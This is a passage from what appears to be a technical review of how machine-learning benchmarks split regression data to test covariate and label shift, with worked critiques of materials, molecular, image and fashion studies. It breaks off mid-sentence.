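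Clusters are harder to interpret than a physical variable. "Concrete older than 28 days" describes a situation an engineer might face, while a k-means cluster often corresponds to no recognizable situation. Splitting by cluster can also shift the targets in ways that are hard to foresee. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings*, predicted measured band gaps, which determine how a semiconductor conducts electricity and absorbs light. For one split, they grouped the materials into eight clusters and tested on the one farthest from the overall average. They also found that band gaps vary smoothly across the space of input features, from high on one side to low on the other. A cluster at the edge is therefore likely to have unusual band gaps as well as unusual inputs.

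### Scaffolds and chemical families

When chemists split molecules by category, they usually use the scaffold, the framework of rings and connecting chains that remains after the side groups are removed. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What drives performance in molecular MPNNs?*, used scaffold splits to compare 84 versions of a neural network on ten tasks. Five of the tasks were regressions, including predicting solubility in water and quantum-chemical properties. They grouped the molecules by scaffold and divided the groups into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1.

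A scaffold is a function of the molecule's structure, so this is a split on inputs. Jiao and colleagues describe it as harder and more realistic than a random split, but how hard it is depends on the target. For example, side groups strongly affect solubility, and the same side groups can occur on both sides of the split. Molecules without rings have no scaffold, so they all fall into one group, however different they are.

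In materials science, researchers often hold out a chemical family. Wang and colleagues sorted compounds by the elements they contain into ten families, such as oxides and silicides, dropped those that fit several families or none, and tested on each family in turn. With a random split, their models' predictions were off by an average of 24 to 30 per cent of the true band gap. Errors were often much larger for a family the model had not seen, especially silicides and antimonides.

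Part of that pattern comes from the targets. For ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, the average relative error was 66 per cent on silicides and 33 per cent on oxides. The absolute error was lower on silicides, at 0.51 electronvolts compared with 0.86 on oxides. The silicides evidently have smaller band gaps, which makes their relative errors larger. Holding out a family therefore changed P(Y), and measuring relative error made that change look like difficulty with new chemistry. The silicide average also comes from only eight compounds.

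Five neural networks trained only on measured band gaps, with carbides left out, had relative errors of 11 to 21 per cent on carbides, below the range for the random split. There were only seven carbides, so this could be luck, but a family can be absent from training and still be easy to predict.

### Held-out groups that are not unusual

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) used 15 rules, based on chemical elements or crystal structure, to split the data for five materials regression tasks. Each rule divided the materials into two groups, and they always held out the smaller group for testing. They trained four kinds of neural network on each split. The error was higher on the held-out group than on ordinary test materials in only 153 of 264 combinations of rule, task and network.

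Some held-out groups were much easier to predict. When Yu and colleagues held out compounds with the chemical formula of a perovskite, the error in predicting their refractive index was 24 to 40 per cent of the error on ordinary test materials. The effect of holding out a group also depended on the target. In two tasks with 10,987 materials each, holding out halides multiplied the error by 3.5 to 4 for the shear modulus, a material's resistance to changes of shape, but slightly reduced it for the bulk modulus, its resistance to compression. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict the bulk modulus from coarse features, such as density and average bond stiffness, without relying on which elements are present.

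They mainly tested whether 15 existing detectors could recognise the held-out materials from a network's internal features. The best detector averaged 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. On three of the five tasks, even a classifier trained with the correct labels did no better than chance on average. Weighted methods often estimate the density ratio with this kind of classifier. If it used these features, it would give every material nearly the same weight, so the weighting would not correct for the shift.

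For high-symmetry crystals, Yu and colleagues compared the held-out group's chemical composition with the training pool's. In several cases, the group's average composition was closer to the pool's average than a random sample from the pool was. They conclude that a group chosen by a rule is not automatically outside the training distribution.

The comparison covers only average composition, but the rule selects on crystal structure. Training and test inputs can also have the same average without overlapping, as in a gap split of normally distributed inputs.

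Yu and colleagues define "cubic" and "high symmetry" by the same crystal symmetry groups, numbers 195 to 230, so the two splits should be identical. Yet for the shear modulus, ALIGNN's error was 75 per cent higher on held-out cubic materials than on ordinary test materials, and 3 per cent lower on held-out high-symmetry ones. The contrast is similar for the other three networks. At least one of the two splits must therefore differ from its published definition, which is another reason for caution about the high-symmetry result.

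## Experiments that split the data on the target

Some researchers choose the test set by target value, usually because they want a model that can find something better than anything in its training data. *FLIP* (Dallago, Mou and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for predicting how well protein variants work, includes such a split. The training variants perform no better than the natural protein and the test variants perform better, because protein engineers want improvements.

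Splitting the data by a rule that depends only on the target preserves P(X|Y), so it produces label shift. However, most of these experiments split at a cut-off, so the training and test targets don't overlap and label-shift weights can't help. The interpretation of the results also depends on how noisy the target is.

### Molecules with rare properties

Antoniuk and colleagues used kernel density estimation to estimate how the values of each property were distributed, then held out the molecules whose values had the lowest density. In a bell-shaped distribution, these molecules lie in the two tails. They used a random sample of the remaining molecules as an ordinary test set. Eight of their ten main tasks use QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules, and the other two use 10,206 molecules that chemists have synthesised. All the property values come from quantum-chemical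 calculations.

Such targets have essentially no noise, so a split on the target is also a split on the input. No training example has a target value that occurs in the test set, so weighting can't correct the shift and the benchmark tests extrapolation.

Across more than 150 combinations of model and task, no model extrapolated well on every property. Even the best model's error on the held-out molecules averaged three times its error on the ordinary test set. Some models came close to their ordinary accuracy on density, heat of formation, heat capacity and zero-point energy, but none did well on dipole moment, which measures how unevenly a molecule's charge is spread, or on three properties related to the energies of its electrons.

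The ratio of the two errors is a poor way to rank models, as the root-mean-square errors for dipole moment show:

| What the models receive | Ordinary test set | Held-out molecules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D structure | 0.37 | 2.28 | 6.2 |
| Graph of atoms and bonds | 0.55 | 2.30 | 4.2 |
| Structure written as text | 0.71 | 2.77 | 3.9 |

The 3D models have the lowest error on both test sets but the worst ratio between the two errors, because their advantage over the other models is much larger on ordinary molecules than on extreme ones.

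Plots of predicted against true values were often S-shaped. The models correctly predicted whether a molecule belonged at the high or low end, but their predictions levelled off near the edge of the training range. An ordinary R², the share of the variance in the targets that a model explains, would hide this failure. Suppose half of the test targets lie around 3 and half around −3, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group, and a model predicts 2.3 for every molecule in the upper group and −2.3 for every molecule in the lower. Its R² is 0.94, although its predictions don't distinguish between molecules in the same group. Antoniuk and colleagues therefore calculate R² separately in each tail and average the two.

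They also tried several ways to improve extrapolation with Chemprop, a widely used graph network. One was to choose its settings by the error on the held-out molecules themselves, which gives the model an unfair advantage. This cut the error by 60 per cent for density, 50 per cent for zero-point energy and 23 per cent for heat of formation, but changed it little for other properties, and the model still could not extrapolate far. Adding some extreme molecules to the training data worked better, improving predictions for seven of the eight QM9 properties. Even a small number of added molecules made a sizeable difference, as one would expect if the main problem is a lack of such molecules in the training data.

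Pretraining on large collections of molecules without property values lowered the ordinary error of three chemical language models by 12 to 35 per cent, but barely changed their average error on held-out molecules. For two of the three models, the R² within the tails fell by 39 and 53 per cent.

In another experiment, Antoniuk and colleagues pretrained Chemprop on one QM9 property for every molecule, including those they would later hold out, and then trained it on a second property as usual. The model had therefore already seen the held-out molecules, but not their values of the second property. Error on these molecules fell whenever the two properties were strongly correlated but rose when the correlation was below 0.35, so familiarity with the molecules was not enough to reduce error. A strongly correlated property also indicates which held-out molecules are likely to have high values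 of the second property, so the improvement is weak evidence that pretraining teaches a model to extrapolate.

### When the correct prediction looks wrong

If the target is noisy, a test set of extreme values penalises even the true regression function. In the running example, where Y is X plus noise, the best prediction is x. Cases with Y = 4 have a mean X of 2, because a target that extreme usually combines a high input with a lucky draw of noise. The correct predictions for these cases therefore average 2, which is 2 too low. In general, the mean squared error of the true regression function among cases with target y is

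y²/4 + ½

This is 0.5 at y = 0 and 4.5 at y = 4. Learning more about the relation between X and Y would not help, because the function is already exact. It is wrong for these cases only because their selection depended on the noise.

Suppose someone holds out the 10 per cent of cases with the most extreme targets, 5 per cent at each end. The true regression function then has a root-mean-square error of 1.64 on the held-out cases, 1.8 times its error of 0.90 on the rest. The squared correlation between its predictions and the targets is 0.50 overall, but only 0.12 within each tail. A model that had learned the relation perfectly would therefore appear to extrapolate badly.

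A model trained on only the middle 90 per cent does worse still. Its training data contain no targets above 2.33, so its best prediction at a given x is the mean of the targets below that limit. At x = 2 this is about 1.4 instead of 2, and at x = 4 it is 1.9 instead of 4. The predictions level off at the edge of the training range and form an S-shaped curve, as many of the molecular models' predictions did. Antoniuk and colleagues attribute their S-shapes to shortcuts, meaning features that work well only within the training distribution. Shortcuts may well be the cause for calculated properties, but with noisy targets the same curve appears even when a model makes the best predictions its training data allow.

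This matters for some molecular data too. Antoniuk and colleagues also tested 4,200 laboratory measurements of lipophilicity, which describes how a compound divides between an oily solvent and water. Some of the most extreme measurements will be extreme partly because of measurement error. Calculated values can also behave like noisy ones if the model receives only a crude description of each molecule, since two molecules with the same description can have different properties.

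FLIP's data are also laboratory measurements, so its low-to-high split has the same problem. The benchmark mainly scores models by rank correlation. This avoids part of the penalty, because predictions that are all too low can still be in the right order. But the correlation within a group of extreme targets still falls, as in the running example. A low score on such a split could mean that the model can't predict which proteins are better, or that the measurements can't reliably separate the best proteins from one another. Repeated measurements of the same variants would help distinguish between these explanations.

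### Counting cells beyond the training range

Extreme targets also cause problems for prediction intervals. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) trained neural networks to count the cells in synthetic microscope images. They trained on 10,000 images with 50 to 150 cells each and tested on 10,000 with 1 to 200. They adjusted every method's intervals to cover exactly 90 per cent of the targets in a separate validation set, which had the same range as the training set.

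Without a shift, all five standard methods tested covered close to 90 per cent of the test targets. With the restricted training range, coverage fell sharply for all five. One of the strongest, a Gaussian ensemble, covered about 59 per cent. It uses five networks that each predict a mean and a variance, and its interval widens when their predictions differ.

That figure is an average over counts inside and outside the training range. If the test counts are spread evenly from 1 to 200, half of the test images fall within that range. If the ensemble achieved the usual 90 per cent coverage on those, it covered only about 28 per cent of the rest. The benchmark would be more informative if it reported coverage for the two groups separately.

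The same problem affects another experiment, in which Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of test counts in four steps. Coverage fell at each step, but the share of test images outside the training range also rose, from zero to about 21, 34, 43 and 50 per cent if the counts are evenly spread. Average coverage would therefore have fallen even if the intervals were no worse for images with 200 cells than for images with 160.

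In the "gap" version, they trained on images with up to 50 cells or at least 150, and tested on the full range. Coverage was slightly better than with the tails missing, but all five methods were still highly overconfident. They repeated both designs with computer-generated pictures of chairs, where the target is the chair's angle, from 0 to 90 degrees. Coverage fell dramatically both when they trained only on angles between 15 and 75 degrees and when they left out those between 30 and 60.

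Label-shift weights would not have helped with any of these. With evenly spread counts, the ratio of test density to training density is the same at every count within the training range, so all the training images would get the same weight, and there are no training images outside that range to weight.

An image almost completely determines how many cells it contains, so here too a split on the target is also a split on the input. Gustafsson and colleagues confirmed that the shift was visible in the images. They rejected a network's prediction when its internal features for an image were unlike those for the training images, and set the threshold to reject 5 per cent of validation images. On the cell images with missing tails, this kept predictions for about 54 per cent of the test set, and coverage rose from 54 to 89 per cent when only those were counted. Checking the inputs this way worked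 nearly perfectly on all the synthetic datasets.

### Six sets of real images

It worked much less well on photographs and medical scans. Gustafsson and colleagues built six datasets from real images, splitting most of them by place or source rather than by target value. In the table, the pixel counts are the number of pixels that show the object in question, and the last column gives the coverage of the five standard methods, which should be 90 per cent:

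| Target | Training and test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth index of an area | Satellite images of different African countries | 82–89% |
| Brain tumour pixels | Different MRI scans, divided at random | 82–89% |
| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | End of contraction; just before contraction | 60–80% |
| Skin lesion pixels | Austria; Australia | 82% at best |
| Cell nucleus pixels | Tissue from different institutions | Mostly 55–70% |
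| Building pixels | Austin and Chicago; West Tyrol in Austria | 81% at best |

No method reached 90 per cent on any of them. Coverage was slightly low even for the brain scans, which were divided at random. One possible reason is that the thousands of validation images are slices from far fewer scans, so they carry less independent information than the same number of images from separate scans would.

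These datasets show how unreliable the intervals can be, but not which shift caused the problem. Moving from American cities to rural Austria changes what buildings look like, how many there are and perhaps how accurately people label them. Gustafsson and colleagues expected milder shifts when they replaced West Tyrol with Vienna or with Kitsap County in Washington State, but coverage showed no clear trend. Across the 12 datasets, coverage was generally worse where the prediction error had risen more, with the cell nuclei the clearest exception.

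The heart dataset comes closest to a split on the target, because the ventricle holds less blood at the end of a contraction than just before one. However, the rule splits the data by the stage of the heartbeat, not by volume. A large heart that has just contracted and a small one that is about to contract can hold the same volume and still look different, so P(X|Y) may have changed as well.

On this dataset, a network that could skip unfamiliar images made predictions for about 71 per cent of the test set, but the coverage of its prediction intervals rose only from 73 to 75 per cent. Gustafsson and colleagues don't know why the method worked on synthetic images but not on real ones. They suggest real images may require better models of the input distribution.

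Noise in the target is another possible explanation. In the running example of label shift, the test inputs follow N(1, 1), and the targets average 1 more than the old model predicts at every x. If the model declined the 5 per cent of training inputs farthest from zero, it would decline 17 per cent of the test inputs, but coverage would stay at 74 per cent because the errors are just as large at ordinary inputs as at unusual ones. Checking the inputs can find errors caused by unfamiliar inputs but not those caused by a change in P(Y|X). The heart results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

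### Resampling the number of likes

Experimenters can also split on the target by sampling instead of using a cut-off. *SHIFT15M* (Kimura, Nakamura and Saito, 2021) used data from IQON, a Japanese fashion website where people posted outfits and others could "like" them. The task was to predict an outfit's number of likes from the user's ID and the prices of the items. To create the shift, Kimura and colleagues chose a mean and variance for the number of likes in the training set and in the test set, then sampled outfits to match. With this method, the ranges of likes in the two sets can overlap, and experimenters can choose the size of the shift.

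They measured the size of the shift by the Wasserstein distance W. For a single variable, this is the average distance by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives the test error of a linear regression without weights, with full importance weights, and with relative weights, which limit how large any weight can become:

| Weights | W = 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
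|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.36 | 10.44 | 17.10 | 28.80 | 39.56 | 48.84 |
| Relative, α = 0.5 | 9.36 | 9.73 | 9.57 | 9.69 | 12.37 | 14.68 |
| Full | 9.36 | 25.67 | 32.58 | 26.83 | 20.19 | 14.52 |

Without weights, the error rises by almost exactly 20 likes as W goes from 30 to 50, or one like for each like of shift. The predictions apparently do not change with the targets at all, which suggests that user IDs and prices are weak predictors of an outfit's popularity. The shift is therefore very damaging, as expected from the theory of label shift.

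This pattern also casts doubt on the units. *SHIFT15M* (Kimura, 2023), a later version of the paper, labels the same figures as mean squared errors. But if predictions miss by about 50 likes, the mean squared error should be around 2,500. The figures look more like average errors in likes.

Full weighting is much worse than no weighting at W = 10 and W = 20, but much better at W = 50. The weights were probably wrong. Correct weights become less reliable as the shift grows, so they should produce the opposite pattern, and with plenty of data the weighted line should do at least as well as the unweighted one. Chance does not explain the result, since the error at W = 10 varied by only about 0.12 between repetitions.

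It is unclear which weights the experiment used. Both versions of the paper define them as q(x) / p(x), the ratio for covariate shift, although a split on the target calls for q(y) / p(y). The results table labels the weights "optimal", which suggests that they came from known densities, and Kimura and colleagues directly set only the distributions of likes. So the program probably calculated the weights from the target. In that case, the error may come from the assumed shape of the distribution. Likes can't fall below zero and are heavily skewed, with a mean of 27 and a median of 9 in the full dataset, so a formula based on a normal distribution could give the wrong ratio.

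The relative weights have a similar discrepancy. In the printed formula, α = 0 gives full weights and α = 1 gives none. But at W = 10 the error rises from 9.34 at α = 0.25 to 11.59 at α = 0.75, closer to the 25.67 for full weights. The program therefore seems to use α the other way round, with a larger α giving stronger weighting. Results at α = 0.5 are unaffected because the two formulas agree there.

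Kimura and colleagues conclude that weighting makes the regression more robust to target shift. Their figures support this for limited weights, but not for full weights at small shifts. The design is still one of the better ones for studying label shift, because the split depends on the target, the size of the shift is adjustable and the sampling probabilities can be known exactly. The *SHIFT15M* software from ZOZO, the company behind the dataset, also includes a version that predicts an item's price from 4,096 image features. Repeating the likes experiment with weights calculated from the actual sampling probabilities would show whether the strange result comes from label shift or from the weights.

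### Skewed training data and balanced tests

In many datasets some target values are rare, and the average error on ordinary test data depends little on how well a model predicts them. Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, therefore trained models on skewed targets and tested them on more evenly distributed ones. One task was to estimate people's ages from about 190,000 photographs, most of them of young and middle-aged adults. Weighting is possible for ages that occur in both sets.

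If the test targets are spread evenly, q(y) is constant, so the label-shift weight is proportional to 1 / p(y). Weighting by inverse frequency, a common remedy for imbalanced data, is therefore importance weighting for an evenly distributed test set. Taking the square root of these weights is equivalent to raising the density ratio to the power ½, a compromise between full weighting and no weighting.

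Yang and colleagues smoothed the histogram of ages before calculating the weights, because a network trained on many people aged 40 and 42 has learned something about people aged 41. They also smoothed the average and spread of the network's internal features across neighbouring ages.

The table shows the average error in years. Common ages have more than 100 training photographs each, and rare ages have fewer than 20:

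| Method | All ages | Common ages | Rare ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 8.06 | 7.23 | 26.33 |
| Square-root weights | 7.87 | 7.24 | 22.76 |
| Square-root weights and both kinds of smoothing | 7.78 | 7.20 | 22.19 |

Most of the improvement for rare ages came from the weights, and smoothing added a little more. Even the best method was wrong by 22 years on average at rare ages. The test set is less balanced than the design suggests. The error for all ages is so close to the error for common ages that the other ages can make up only about a tenth of the test photographs.

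The high error at rare ages has two sources. First, the network has few examples of very old people to learn from. Second, a face doesn't reveal a person's exact age, so if most people in the training data are younger, the best guess for an ambiguous face is a younger age. The second source would remain even with unlimited training data from the same distribution.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022) addressed the second source in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*. They wanted a model f(x) that is right for evenly distributed targets, but had only skewed data to train it on. They assumed that, with evenly distributed targets, Y given x is normal with mean f(x) and variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of Y given x in the training data, by multiplying this normal density by p(y) and rescaling. Fitting that distribution by maximum likelihood means minimising

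(y − f(x))² / (2σ²) + log ∫ N(y′; f(x), σ²) p(y′) dy′

where N(y′; f(x), σ²) is the normal density at y′. The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is large when f(x) is close to common training targets, so it discourages the model from favouring common values. No training example gets a large weight, which avoids one of the main problems with importance weighting.

In the running example, the best prediction for evenly distributed targets is 2x instead of x. These are the mean squared errors of the two predictors:

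| Cases | Error of x | Error of 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Y = 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Y = 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Average over training distribution | 1 | 2 |

The balanced predictor is equally accurate at every target value, but it is better than the ordinary one only for targets more than 2.45 from zero, which make up about 8 per cent of the training distribution. On ordinary data its average error is twice the ordinary predictor's. A model may therefore score better on a balanced test set because it has been adjusted for a different distribution of targets, without having learned more about the relation between inputs and targets. Whether that adjustment is an improvement depends on where people will use the model. The ordinary predictor is the right one for predicting the ages of people who resemble the training sample, but larger errors on common cases may be worth accepting if rare cases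 matter more, as they might when screening for a severe disease.

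## Experiments that control or combine both shifts

Studies that split on inputs have mostly used different datasets and models from studies that split on the target, so their errors are hard to compare. A few researchers have run both kinds of split on the same data.

### New hosts and extreme energies

Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, predicted the formation energies of layered compounds, in which foreign atoms sit between the layers of a host crystal. Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Their dataset pairs 188 host structures with 48 inserted elements, which gives 9,024 compounds. They divided it in four ways:

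- **Random split.** A random fifth of the compounds forms the test set.
- **Host split.** About a fifth of the data forms the test set, and no host composition appears on both sides. The test energies stay within the training range.
- **Energy split.** The test set contains every compound with an energy of at least 0.1 or at most −1.7 electronvolts per atom.
- **Combined split.** If any compound of a host reaches 0.4 or −2.6, all compounds of that host go into the test set.

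The table gives root-mean-square errors, in electronvolts per atom, for two models. The first feeds features from three pretrained graph networks into support vector regression, a kernel method. The second, CGCNN, is a single pretrained graph network trained further on each split. The standard deviations in the last column are calculated from the published errors and R² values, and they are nearly the same whichever model's results are used.

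| Split | Kernel model | CGCNN | Standard deviation of test energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Host | 0.099 | 0.120 | 0.56 |
| Energy | 0.205 | 0.378 | 1.29 |
| Combined | 0.199 | 0.308 | 1.08 |

The host split keeps the test energies within the training range but doesn't match the training distribution. The test energies are about a quarter less spread out than under the random split, so P(Y) changed along with the hosts. Staying within the range is a much weaker condition than matching the target marginal, because even a test set drawn entirely from the top tenth of the training values would stay within the range.

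The difference in spread also affects which split looks harder. The kernel model's error is twice as large on the energy split as on the host split, but its R² is slightly better (0.975 versus 0.969) because extreme energies vary more. CGCNN does worse on the energy split by both measures.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi describe the energy split as testing familiar hosts with unfamiliar energies. The split doesn't guarantee this, since a host whose compounds all have energies below −1.7 would be missing from the training data. Because the energies come from a calculation with essentially no noise, the split also leaves out a region of the inputs.

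The combined split is a split on inputs because it moves whole hosts, although the choice of hosts depends on their energies. Its test set contains both ordinary and extreme energies, and its thresholds are wider than those of the energy split, so its slightly lower error doesn't show that unfamiliar hosts add no difficulty. To separate the two effects, one could hold out some hosts entirely, remove extreme energies from the training data for the others, and report four errors, one for each combination of familiar or new hosts with ordinary or extreme energies.

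The kernel model outperformed CGCNN on all four splits. Its error was 13 per cent lower on the random split, 18 per cent lower on the host split and 46 per cent lower on the energy split, where CGCNN's predictions clustered near the training range. Sugiura and Mizoguchi credit the ability of simple regressors to continue a trend, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model uses a Gaussian kernel, whose predictions level off far from the training inputs. It probably succeeded because most compounds with extreme energies resemble training compounds with the same host.

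A test on alloys also suggests that the features matter. Sugiura and Mizoguchi trained on alloys from the 2018 release of a materials database and tested on those added by 2021. They reported errors separately for test energies inside and above the training range:

| Model | Inside the range | Above the range |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel model, pretrained features | 0.151 | 0.881 |
| Kernel model, hand-designed features | 0.240 | 2.262 |
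| CGCNN | 0.332 | 2.778 |

The overall errors imply that only about 9 per cent of the test alloys lay above the range. These alloys account for about three-quarters of the first model's total squared error and 87 per cent of CGCNN's, so a single average over the test set would mostly reflect the errors on them.

### Unusual structures and unusual values

In *Structure-based out-of-distribution (OOD) materials property prediction* (2024), Omee, Fu and colleagues built a larger set of paired tests from three datasets, on refractive index, shear modulus and the formation energy of perovskites. To find unusual structures, they described each material by 1,024 numbers based on its electrons and atomic surroundings, compressed these to two dimensions, and took the 500 materials in the sparsest regions. They grouped these materials into 50 clusters and picked one from each. For unusual target values,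 they took the 500 materials whose values were in the sparsest parts of the distribution, then clustered and picked from them in the same way. A second version of each test adds the nearest neighbours of each chosen material.

*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten models on these tests. Three of them, MEGNet, SchNet and DimeNet++, have normal errors on a random split but very large ones on every other split. On those splits, their errors for the shear modulus are about 1.2 to 1.6 in the base-10 logarithm, or a factor of 17 to 37. Because the failures are so similar on every shifted test, they look more like a fault in training or scaling than an effect of the shift. Two other models, coGN and coNGN, have almost identical errors on all the shifted tests.

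The following table leaves out the three failures and coNGN, and shows how well the rankings of the remaining six models agree between unusual structures and unusual values. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Task | Single materials | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | −0.43 | 0.09 |
| Shear modulus | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Perovskite formation energy | 0.94 | 0.94 |

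The rankings mostly agree for the two mechanical or energetic properties but not for refractive index. Six models are too few for precise correlations, and the test on single materials covers only 50 materials. Zhang and colleagues traced their own model's poor refractive index result on unusual structures to one very large error. The disagreement may therefore come from a few materials rather than a general difference between the two shifts.

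The tests of unusual values were surprisingly easy. In all three tasks, four of the six models had lower errors on single materials with unusual values than on the random split, but higher errors on single materials with unusual structures.

This is partly because the tests hold out one material or one small cluster at a time and train on everything else. The training distribution of Y hardly changes, and a model tested on one very high refractive index has trained on others. BOOM, by contrast, removes all the rarest values from training at once. The random split also leaves out a fifth of the data, so its models have less to learn from.

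A material with a rare property value may have an ordinary structure. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) warns that splits based on global descriptions of materials can leave training and test materials structurally similar, even in tests of unusual structures. It proposes clustering materials by the detailed arrangement of atoms around each atom instead.

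### Melting points with two kinds of split

In *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models*, Fan, Guo and colleagues (2025) used both scaffold splits and splits by property value. They added a penalty to the training loss that encourages a model's predictions to change by the usual amount when one chemical group replaces another. For example, if replacing one ring with another typically lowers solubility by a certain amount, the penalty encourages the model to predict a drop of that size.

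Melting point is the only measured property for which their main results cover both kinds of split. With 100,000 training molecules and a scaffold split, adding the penalty reduced the error of GEM, a pretrained graph network, from 38.3 °C to 37.4 °C. For the property split, they trained on molecules that melt below 231 °C and tested on the tenth with the highest melting points. They report an error of 99.0 °C with the penalty and 93.2 °C without it, yet conclude that the penalty helped. Either the two errors were swapped or the penalty made predictions worse, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking is the same on both splits.

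Fan and colleagues estimated the experimental error at about 35 °C from duplicate measurements, so most of the error under the scaffold split could be noise in the data. Noise also makes the property split look harder than it is, as it does with any test set of extreme measurements, but noise alone can't explain an error above 90 °C. Even if the tenth of the data used for testing contained the largest measurement errors in the whole dataset, normally distributed noise of 35 °C would give a perfect model an error of only about 73 °C, so the actual model must also have failed to extrapolate.

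Fan and colleagues removed the noise in a test on molecular weight. They trained on molecules of 160 to 600 daltons and tested on heavier ones, up to 700 daltons, using the number of atoms of each element as inputs. GEM's error was 29.5 daltons, slightly worse than predicting the average test weight for every molecule. With the penalty, the error was 0.007 daltons. The rules were exact differences between atomic masses, so they gave the model nearly the whole formula. An ordinary linear regression on the same atom counts could have learned the formula without any rules. The test therefore shows how much the right assumptions help with extrapolation, but it is weak evidence about properties with unknown formulas.

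### Shifts made to order

Instead of looking for existing groups that differ in the right way, researchers can resample data to produce a shift of a chosen type and size. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, do this to train a neural network that reads labelled rows of a table and predicts the targets of the other rows. They generate synthetic tables from random causal models and create label shift for regression in four steps:

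1. Generate a pool of rows and cut the range of the target into 10 bins.
2. Give each bin a random score u.
3. Weight each row by exp(τu), where u is its bin's score, and redraw rows in proportion to the weights.
4. Adjust τ until the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution is 0.1.

The weight depends only on Y, so P(X|Y) stays the same apart from sampling error. A divergence of 0.1 is mild. With two equally common classes, it would change their shares to about 72 and 28 per cent. If 1,000 training examples were weighted to match the new shares, their effective sample size would be about 840.

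The bins limit which label shifts are possible. The relative frequencies of targets within a bin stay the same, and no target can fall outside the original range. Because neighbouring bins get unrelated scores, the shift changes abruptly from one bin to the next, unlike a general rise in prices or temperatures.

To create covariate shift, Li and colleagues favour rows whose inputs lie near a random point. A third type of shift changes P(X|Y) while keeping the share of each target bin fixed, though the distribution of targets within a bin can still change. They call this conditional shift, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2013.

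All three shifts have the same divergence but can differ in how much harm they do. In the running example, where Y is X plus noise, suppose that each shift moves a mean by enough to give a divergence of 0.1. The covariate shift moves the mean of X by 0.45 and leaves the old predictor's error at 1. The label shift moves the mean of Y by 0.63 and raises the error to 1.1. The third shift moves X by a constant amount at every Y, with P(Y) fixed, and also raises the error to 1.1.

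Half of TAFFY's synthetic tasks mix rows from two to four differently sampled or altered versions of a causal model. The labelled rows and the rows to predict contain the same mixture, so the tasks don't test how accurate a model is when training and test data differ. The finished model had the best average rank on five collections of regression datasets, which shows good general accuracy but not accuracy under shift. Li and colleagues measured the separate contribution of the mixed tasks only on classification. Someone could easily turn the method into a benchmark for shift by training on one version of a causal model and testing on another.

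*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) is such a benchmark, but only for classification. Garg and colleagues started with 56 pairs of training and test sets, such as photographs and drawings of the same objects, from 14 collections of images, text and tables. The two sets in each pair already differed in P(X|Y) but had the same or nearly the same class proportions. Garg and colleagues then drew new class proportions for each test set at random, at four levels of severity, and also kept the original proportions for comparison, which gave them 560 pairs.

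"RLSbench: Domain Adaptation Under Relaxed Label Shift" uses the term "relaxed label shift" for a combined shift in which P(Y) can change by any amount while P(X|Y) changes only a little. Its example is the COVID-19 epidemic, in which the share of positive tests changed at the same time as treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself.

In RLSbench, Garg and colleagues tested 13 methods that use unlabelled test inputs to adapt a classifier. Many improved on an unadapted classifier when the class proportions stayed the same, but did worse than it when the proportions changed severely. Earlier work had shown this mainly for methods that train a network to produce similar features for training and test data. RLSbench found it in every popular kind of method it tested, including those that train on a model's own predictions.

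They could often recover lost accuracy in two steps. During training, they balanced the classes, using the model's own predictions as labels for the test inputs. After training, they adjusted the classifier to an estimate of the class proportions in the test data. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same.

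Whether the same holds for regression is an open question. Random proportions for ten target bins would be easy to generate, but the second step would require estimating q(y) / p(y) at every target value, which is often an ill-posed problem. RLSbench combines each natural difference between datasets with several degrees of change in P(Y), so one can see what the change in P(Y) adds. This is its most useful feature, and it would carry over to regression easily.

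### Models of joint shift

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* proposed **sparse joint shift**, in which the joint distribution of the target and a few inputs can change in any way. The distribution of the other inputs, given the target and those few, stays the same.

Suppose that the estate agent's inputs are district and floor area. In the new data, prices have risen in one district and fallen in another, and the mix of districts is different. This is a sparse joint shift if homes in the same district that sell for the same price still have the same distribution of sizes. The density ratio then depends only on district and price:

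w = q(district, price) / p(district, price)

The assumption is equivalent to label shift when no inputs belong to the changing group, and it allows any shift when all of them do.

**Factorizable joint shift** places no limit on the number of inputs that change, but requires the density ratio to be a function of x times a function of y:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = a(x) b(y)

Covariate shift is the case where b is constant, and label shift is the case where a is constant. The estate agent's shift generally doesn't fit this form, because the change in each price's frequency depends on the district.

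An experimenter can create a factorizable shift by splitting the data so that the odds of assigning a point to the test set are a function of x times a function of y. In the running example, odds proportional to exp(αx + βy) produce test sets in which the best predictor is x + β and the old predictor's excess error is β², for any α. Varying α and β separately would give a grid of combined shifts with known density ratios.

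Tasche extended the theory of factorizable shift from classes to targets of any kind, including continuous ones. The factors a and b are usually not the ratios of the two marginals. They are related to them by

q(x) / p(x) = a(x) E_train[b(Y) | X = x]

q(y) / p(y) = b(y) E_train[a(X) | Y = y]

The new regression function is

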